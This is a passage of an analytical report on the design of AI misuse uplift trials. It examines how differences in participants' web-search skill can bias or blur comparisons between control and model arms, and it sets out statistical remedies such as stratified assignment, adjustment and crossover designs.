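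The few results for particular groups conflict. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot made finding information feel easier for people who knew less at the start. This supports the idea that chatbots narrow the gap, but only in perceived effort, and the comparison was with a single guide rather than the whole web. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, report that searching with a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

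Evidence from workplaces leans towards AI narrowing the gap between more and less skilled people. Spatharioti and colleagues review earlier studies of customer service, consulting and programming in which less skilled or less experienced people gained more from AI. The consultants also became less accurate on tasks that the AI handled badly. In the hacking contest described earlier, however, AI agents seemed to help experienced teams more. Who gains most may depend on whether a person can simply accept the model's output or has to direct and check it.

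Two other recent comparisons show how recruitment and chance can hide differences between searchers. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025) compared Bing with Bing Copilot, using only students who often used search engines to learn and had already used LLMs. This probably excluded the weakest searchers, whose results would be the best evidence on whether AI narrows the differences between searchers. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment on finding live events with 362 people. By chance, 38 per cent of those assigned to a chatbot had a college degree, compared with 24 per cent of those who searched with filters. The researchers adjusted for education, but that corrects for differences in search skill only to the extent that the two are correlated.

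### What carries over to misuse trials

Participants in misuse trials almost certainly differ in how well they search, too. If adults vary this much when looking for tax forms, there is no good reason to think they are all equally able to find and interpret a virology paper. The size of the differences may not be the same, because misuse tasks take much longer and involve specialist sources.

A good searcher's relative advantage can grow with the number of facts a task requires and shrink when there is time to try again. Suppose a plan needs ten separate facts, and a good searcher has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one and a poorer searcher 80 per cent. With one attempt at each fact, the good searcher finds all ten 35 per cent of the time and the poorer searcher 11 per cent. If both can make a second, independent attempt at whatever they missed, the figures rise to 90 and 66 per cent.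 The good searcher goes from being about three times as likely to find everything to less than one and a half times as likely. Real second attempts are often not independent, because someone who doesn't know the technical term for a method may fail repeatedly for the same reason. This is likely to be where novices struggle most with specialist subjects.

The findings about chatbots are harder to apply to misuse trials. Xu et al. and Spatharioti et al. compared a model with a search engine, but participants in the model arm of a misuse trial usually have both. Good searchers in that arm can check the model's claims against published sources, and might avoid the losses that educated people suffered on the fact-checking task. Poor searchers could gain more than they would from a model alone, because they can look up terms it suggests, or they could gain less if they trust its mistakes. Both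 experiments used models from 2023. Current models make fewer errors on simple facts, so the error rates in these experiments are out of date, although people may still fail to notice errors.

The misuse trials provide little evidence about differences in search skill. None of those discussed here is known to have tested search skill before assigning participants to arms, though some research teams may hold unpublished data. The nearest substitutes, such as the laboratory trial's count of YouTube searches and Amazon's record of participants' experience with LLMs, do not measure search skill.

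## How search skill can change a trial's result, and what designers can do

Search skill can affect a trial's result in three ways. One arm may end up with better searchers by luck (chance imbalance). A mix of good and poor searchers also spreads out the scores in both arms, and this noise can hide a real effect. A model may also help poor searchers more than good ones, or the reverse (effect modification). Recruiting more people reduces the harm from chance imbalance and noise, but it doesn't remove effect modification.

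### Chance imbalance

Random assignment evens out search skill only on average, so a single trial can still be lopsided. The typical gap between the arms' average skill depends on the size of each arm:

standard deviation of the gap = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of search skill among the participants, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in the two arms.

| Comparison | Size of the arms | Standard deviation of the gap | Range that covers 95% of trials |
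|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's main comparison | 4 and 8 teams | 0.61 s | 1.20 s either way |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, web against Mythos Preview | 6 and 12 people | 0.50 s | 0.98 s either way |
| OpenAI's experts, or its students | 25 and 25 people | 0.28 s | 0.55 s either way |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 people | 0.16 s | 0.32 s either way |

In the RAND study, s is the spread in skill between teams. Teams of three probably differ less in skill than individuals do, because strong and weak members partly offset each other.

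A gap in search skill between the arms changes the scores more when skill and score are more closely related, but no misuse trial has measured that relationship. RAND's viability scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points within each arm. If a team's search skill correlated at 0.5 with its score, a typical imbalance of 0.61 standard deviations in skill would move the difference between the arms by about 0.27 points (0.5 × 0.61 × 0.9), compared with the 0.22-point difference RAND observed.

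Confidence intervals and p-values already account for chance differences between groups, even in characteristics nobody measured. Suggesting that the control group happened to search badly therefore doesn't add a new reason to doubt a result. However, the same chance difference can affect several results at once. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a single control group, so if that group happened to contain poor searchers, both models would have looked more helpful than they were.

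Even a fairly large trial can have arms that are uneven in education. Hong and colleagues report that in the laboratory trial, 12 of the 77 people in the model arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 of the 76 in the control arm. The arms did not differ significantly in education overall (p = 0.256), and education is only a rough guide to search skill, so this doesn't show that people in the model arm searched better.

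### Noise

Even when the arms are equally skilled on average, variation in skill within each arm makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in each arm and a model truly adds 12 points. With 25 people per arm, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, and a trial would find a significant gain only about 55 per cent of the time.

If search skill has a correlation of 0.5 with scores, it accounts for a quarter of their variance (0.5² = 0.25). Removing that quarter would cut the standard error to 4.9 points and raise the chance of detecting the gain to about 67 per cent. That would help, but the trial would still miss the gain about a third of the time. The remaining variance comes from sources such as subject knowledge, effort and grading.

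Researchers could also reduce the noise by recruiting people who search about equally well, but the result would then apply only to people like the participants.

### Effect modification

Suppose that poor searchers succeed 10 per cent of the time with only the web and good searchers 40 per cent, and that a model brings both groups to 50 per cent. Researchers would then measure an uplift of 40 percentage points if they recruited only poor searchers, and 10 points if they recruited only good ones.

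| Participants | Web alone | Web and model | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All poor searchers | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5.0 |
| 80% poor, 20% good | 16% | 50% | 34 points | 3.1 |
| Half and half | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 2.0 |
| 20% poor, 80% good | 34% | 50% | 16 points | 1.5 |
| All good searchers | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |

The model, the web and the task are the same in every row. Two teams could both run flawless trials, but one might recruit mostly poor searchers and report a gain of 34 points, while the other recruits mostly good searchers and reports 16. If the threshold were a ratio of 2, as it was for Anthropic's expert trials, the same model would be over it in the first trial and under it in the second.

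A larger sample doesn't solve this. With 100 people per arm, the half-and-half trial would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 38 points for the average gain. With 10,000 per arm, the interval would be about 24 to 26 points, and the arms would be almost perfectly balanced in search skill. But the gain would still be 40 points for half of the participants and 10 for the other half.

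The average uplift of 25 percentage points is correct for a population with the same mix of poor and good searchers as the trial, but nobody knows the mix among potential attackers. The average also doesn't show that poor searchers benefit more. Among 100 poor and 100 good searchers, access to the model would lead to 50 extra successes, 40 of them among the poor searchers.

These numbers are invented, and the real pattern could be the opposite. If good searchers also get more out of a model, a trial of poor searchers would understate how much the model helps a skilled user.

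Whether an effect varies between groups can also depend on how researchers measure it. If a model raised poor searchers' success rate from 10 to 20 per cent and good searchers' from 40 to 50 per cent, both groups would gain 10 percentage points, but the risk ratio would be 2 for poor searchers and 1.25 for good ones. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results could report either a uniform effect or a varying one.

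### Why small trials can't settle the question

A test for effect modification compares two gains, one for each kind of searcher. Each gain comes from only half of the participants, so the difference between the two gains has twice the standard error of the overall gain. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that such a test needs about four times the sample of the main comparison. This multiple assumes that the two gains differ by as much as the overall gain. If they differ by half as much, the multiple is 16.

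In the worked example, the gains differ by 30 points, which is unusually large. A trial of 100 people, split evenly by arm and by skill, would still detect the difference only about 38 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 290 people, or more than 1,000 if the gains differed by 15 points. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. The laboratory trial had 153, so its subgroup tests could easily have missed a large difference between kinds of participant.

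The guidelines also recommend a stricter p-value threshold for new claims about AI (0.005 instead of 0.05) and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, the main comparison would need about 330 people. Four times that is more than 1,300, which few biology trials could recruit or pay for. Researchers with smaller samples can still follow the more modest advice to state that their trial is too small for subgroup tests.

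### Unequal preparation

Even without bad luck, a trial can favour the model if researchers prepare participants better for using AI than for searching. Hong et al. and OpenAI taught participants to use AI, and Amazon tried to balance its groups by AI experience, but none of them is known to have done the same for search.

The guidelines warn against combining access to AI with extra training in the model arm, because a gain could then come from either. Giving both arms a lesson in using AI doesn't remove the problem, because only the model arm can apply it. Suppose that, without any lessons, people average 40 marks with the web and 55 with the web and a model. An AI lesson that adds 5 marks to the model arm raises the measured gain from 15 to 20. A search lesson might then add 5 marks to the control arm and 2 to the model arm, since people with a model also search, and the gain would fall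 to 17.

Teaching participants to use AI but not to search can be reasonable, since people have usually had more practice at searching. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about the tools. A company that wants to avoid underestimating a model therefore has good reason to train people first.

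However, the same argument applies to people who are new to scientific databases. If researchers train people only in AI, they compare trained AI users with untrained searchers, and they should describe the result that way.

Designers have at least as much reason to balance the arms on search skill as on AI experience. Search skill affects scores in both arms, while AI experience mainly affects scores in the model arm because control participants can't use AI.

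### Testing search skill before assignment

Researchers can reduce several of these problems by giving participants a short search test before anyone knows which arm they will join. Participants could answer a few questions on a harmless technical subject using only the web, while researchers record their answers and times. The questions should be harder than those Hargittai used in 2001, since a test can't separate good searchers from poor ones if nearly everyone gets full marks. The subject should also be unfamiliar to all participants, or the test will partly measure what they already know.

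An hour-long search test would add less than 1 per cent to the 156 hours that Hong and colleagues offered each participant. In Meta's cyber study, it would have taken as long as the whole web-only period. A shorter test would be less reliable. If true search skill correlates at 0.6 with trial scores, but half of the variation in test results is luck, the correlation between test results and trial scores falls to about 0.42.

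The timing of a search test matters because access to a model can change how people search. The guidelines call for collecting baseline data, including performance on a practice task, before random assignment. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth laboratory session, after participants had spent four sessions in their assigned arms. Answers about age or education wouldn't have changed by then, but a search test could have picked up the effects of working with or without a model.

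Once researchers have test results, they can use stratified assignment, dividing participants into groups by skill and randomly assigning people to arms within each group. If skill follows a bell curve, splitting people at the median and putting half of each group in each arm removes almost two thirds of the variance of the chance gap. With 25 people per arm, the typical gap falls from 0.28 s to about 0.17 s. Stratifying also ensures that both arms contain good and poor searchers, which makes later comparisons between them easier.

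Stratified assignment is difficult when people join a trial one at a time, because researchers don't yet know what the median will be. It also becomes unworkable when researchers stratify by too many characteristics. Three levels of search skill, three of AI literacy and two of subject knowledge make 18 groups, which leaves fewer than three people per group on average in a trial of 50. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people attended in the morning or afternoon, to ensure there was enough laboratory space. They assigned all 153 participants in one batch, so they could also have stratified by the results of a search test.

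### Adjusting for search skill

Researchers can also use the test results for statistical adjustment. They estimate how trial scores rise with search skill, then compare the arms as if their members had been equally skilled. This corrects for a chance imbalance in skill between the arms and removes some of the noise. If test results and trial scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment leaves a share 1 − r² of the original variance in scores.

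| Correlation (r) | Variance left (1 − r²) | Unadjusted trial that would be as precise as an adjusted trial of 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 55 people |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67 people |
| 0.7 | 51% | 98 people |

A weak test therefore helps about as much as adding five participants, and a very good one helps almost as much as doubling the size of the trial. The calculation assumes that scores rise steadily with skill, and at a similar rate in both arms. If a model brought everyone to the same level, as in the worked example, skill would predict scores only in the control arm, and adjusting for it would help less.

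Researchers need to choose how to adjust for search skill before they see the results. Otherwise they could try several adjustments and report the one that gives the answer they prefer. Adjustment also doesn't show whether a model helps some searchers more than others unless the analysis allows the model's effect to vary with skill.

### Teaching people to search

A search lesson would make the two arms' preparation more equal, and it might reduce noise if the weakest searchers learned the most. It would also change which attackers the control arm represents. A trained group fairly represents attackers who have learned to use scientific databases, but it is better at searching than attackers who type a question into a search engine and give up.

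Researchers could measure how much search skill matters by teaching search to half of each arm. A trial of 100 people would then have four groups of 25: lesson only, model only, both, and neither. If an hour's lesson gave people most of the benefit of the model, the model would look more like a substitute for basic research skills than a source of new capability. This design needs few extra participants, because everyone counts toward estimating both the lesson's effect and the model's. Testing whether the lesson changes the model's effect would take a much larger sample.

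### Giving each person both conditions

In a crossover trial, each person works under both conditions, so differences in search skill largely cancel out. The first part of the trial by Zhang and colleagues used this design. If people's scores under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial of 50 people would be as precise as a trial with separate arms and 200 people in total.

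This is a very large saving, but the design works only if little carries over from one task to the next. Carryover was a weakness of both that trial and Meta's cyber study. It may be a minor problem for short, unrelated questions, but it rules out the design for studying how people learn a laboratory skill, since someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it before trying with the web.

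In a crossover trial, researchers who want to know whether the model's benefit depends on search skill need to measure that skill separately from the web-only task. Some people with low web-only scores will have had bad luck on that task and would have done better next time even without the model. If researchers classed everyone with a low score as a poor searcher, the model would seem to help poor searchers more even if it helped everyone equally. A separate search test avoids this because bad luck on the test doesn't also lower the score used to calculate each person's gain from the model.

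### Search records and results by skill level

Search records take little extra work to collect, since researchers often record searches anyway to catch cheating. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that the unusually detailed logs from uplift studies let researchers closely check what participants did. In a control arm, researchers could use these logs to separate people who never found a useful page from those who found one and misread it. A model that mainly points users to sources would help the first group, while one that explains sources would help the second.

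The records can't replace a test before assignment. Hong and colleagues found that the model arm made fewer web searches than the control arm, so access to a model had changed the behaviour that the records measure. If researchers adjusted for the number of searches, they might remove part of the effect they want to estimate. Records from a biological trial also list dangerous search terms and pages, so researchers may be able to publish only summaries.

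Researchers who have tested search skill should also report both arms' results for good, middling and poor searchers, with margins of error. In a trial with 25 people per arm, each group would have about eight people per arm, so the results would be too uncertain to interpret alone. They would be more useful if several trials used the same test and other researchers could combine the data. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks because of the "huge economies of scale", and adding a standard search test to such a library would take little extra work.

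The next table compares the remedies. It doesn't list a search test separately because the test only provides measurements that several of the other remedies need.

| Remedy | Chance imbalance | Noise | Effect modification | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified assignment | Reduces it | Little effect by itself | Makes it easier to study | Testing people before assignment |
| Statistical adjustment | Corrects for it | Reduces it | No effect by itself | Needs a good test and a plan fixed in advance |
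| Search training | Little effect | May reduce it | May reduce it | Changes what the control arm represents |
| Crossover trial | Largely removes it | Greatly reduces it | Can measure it with a separate test | Learning carries over between tasks |
| Search records | No effect | No effect | May help explain it | Sensitive data, affected by access to the model |
| Results by skill level | No effect | No effect | Can reveal it | Very small groups |

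Designers of most misuse trials would probably get the most benefit for their effort from a one-hour search test, an adjustment for search skill planned in advance, and a table of results by skill level. None of these steps changes what the control group may do during the trial, so the results would still be comparable with those of earlier trials.

### What practitioners and standards recommend

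Practitioners already use most of these remedies for AI literacy. Paskov and colleagues list differences in AI literacy among nine main challenges for uplift studies. They warn that these differences can distort the comparison if the arms are uneven, and can limit whom the results apply to if participants are unlike the people of interest. Their interviewees proposed screening people for AI skill, stratifying by earlier experience, giving introductory training and adjusting for skill in the analysis. All four would also work for search skill, which the paper's main text does not mention.

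These interviews do not prove that practitioners ignore search skill. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they contacted, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, although companies run many of the misuse trials. The interviews also covered fields such as education and law, where the control group may not need to search at all.

The interviewees wanted clearer rules for control groups. They suggested that researchers state which technology or way of working the AI replaces, and that each field adopt standard sets of control conditions where possible. For misuse trials, a standard set could specify the databases, journal access and search training that every control group receives.

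Search skill may also affect contamination of the control arm. Rewards for good performance can make participants try as hard as a motivated attacker would, but Paskov and colleagues note that rewards also give the control group a reason to cheat. Poor searchers have the most to gain from secretly using a chatbot. If they cheat more often than good searchers, contamination will raise the weakest scores in the control arm and could hide a large benefit of the model to poor searchers.

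*STREAM (ChemBio)* mainly covers tests of a model without human users, so it is only partly relevant to a control arm. It requires developers who compare a model's score with human performance to describe who the people were, how they were recruited and how well they did. Its reporting template also has entries for education, professional experience, time allowed, permitted tools and rewards, but not for search skill. Reporting these details would still make many control groups easier to interpret. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that it is often impossible to tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week.

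STREAM also includes preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It warns that uplift may depend on many characteristics of the user, and that researchers don't yet fully understand which ones matter. This is a good reason to measure search skill, but STREAM instead recommends choosing participants who resemble the people the researchers are worried about. It is hard to match participants to attackers on search skill because nobody knows how well attackers search.

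*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the most detailed advice, but none of its 33 guidelines mentions search skill. Several could cover it, such as those on planning comparisons by "baseline skill", measuring task performance before assignment, and justifying the choice of control condition. However, the guideline on stratified assignment mentions only AI literacy and subject expertise, and another describes these as the factors expected to most affect how much AI helps. A team that follows the guidelines closely could therefore measure how well participants use AI, which the control group doesn't have, without measuring how well they search the web.

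Other researchers have not yet systematically reviewed or tried out the proposed guidelines. Adding search skill to the lists of what to measure before assignment and what to balance between the arms would require an agreed test but no new statistical method.
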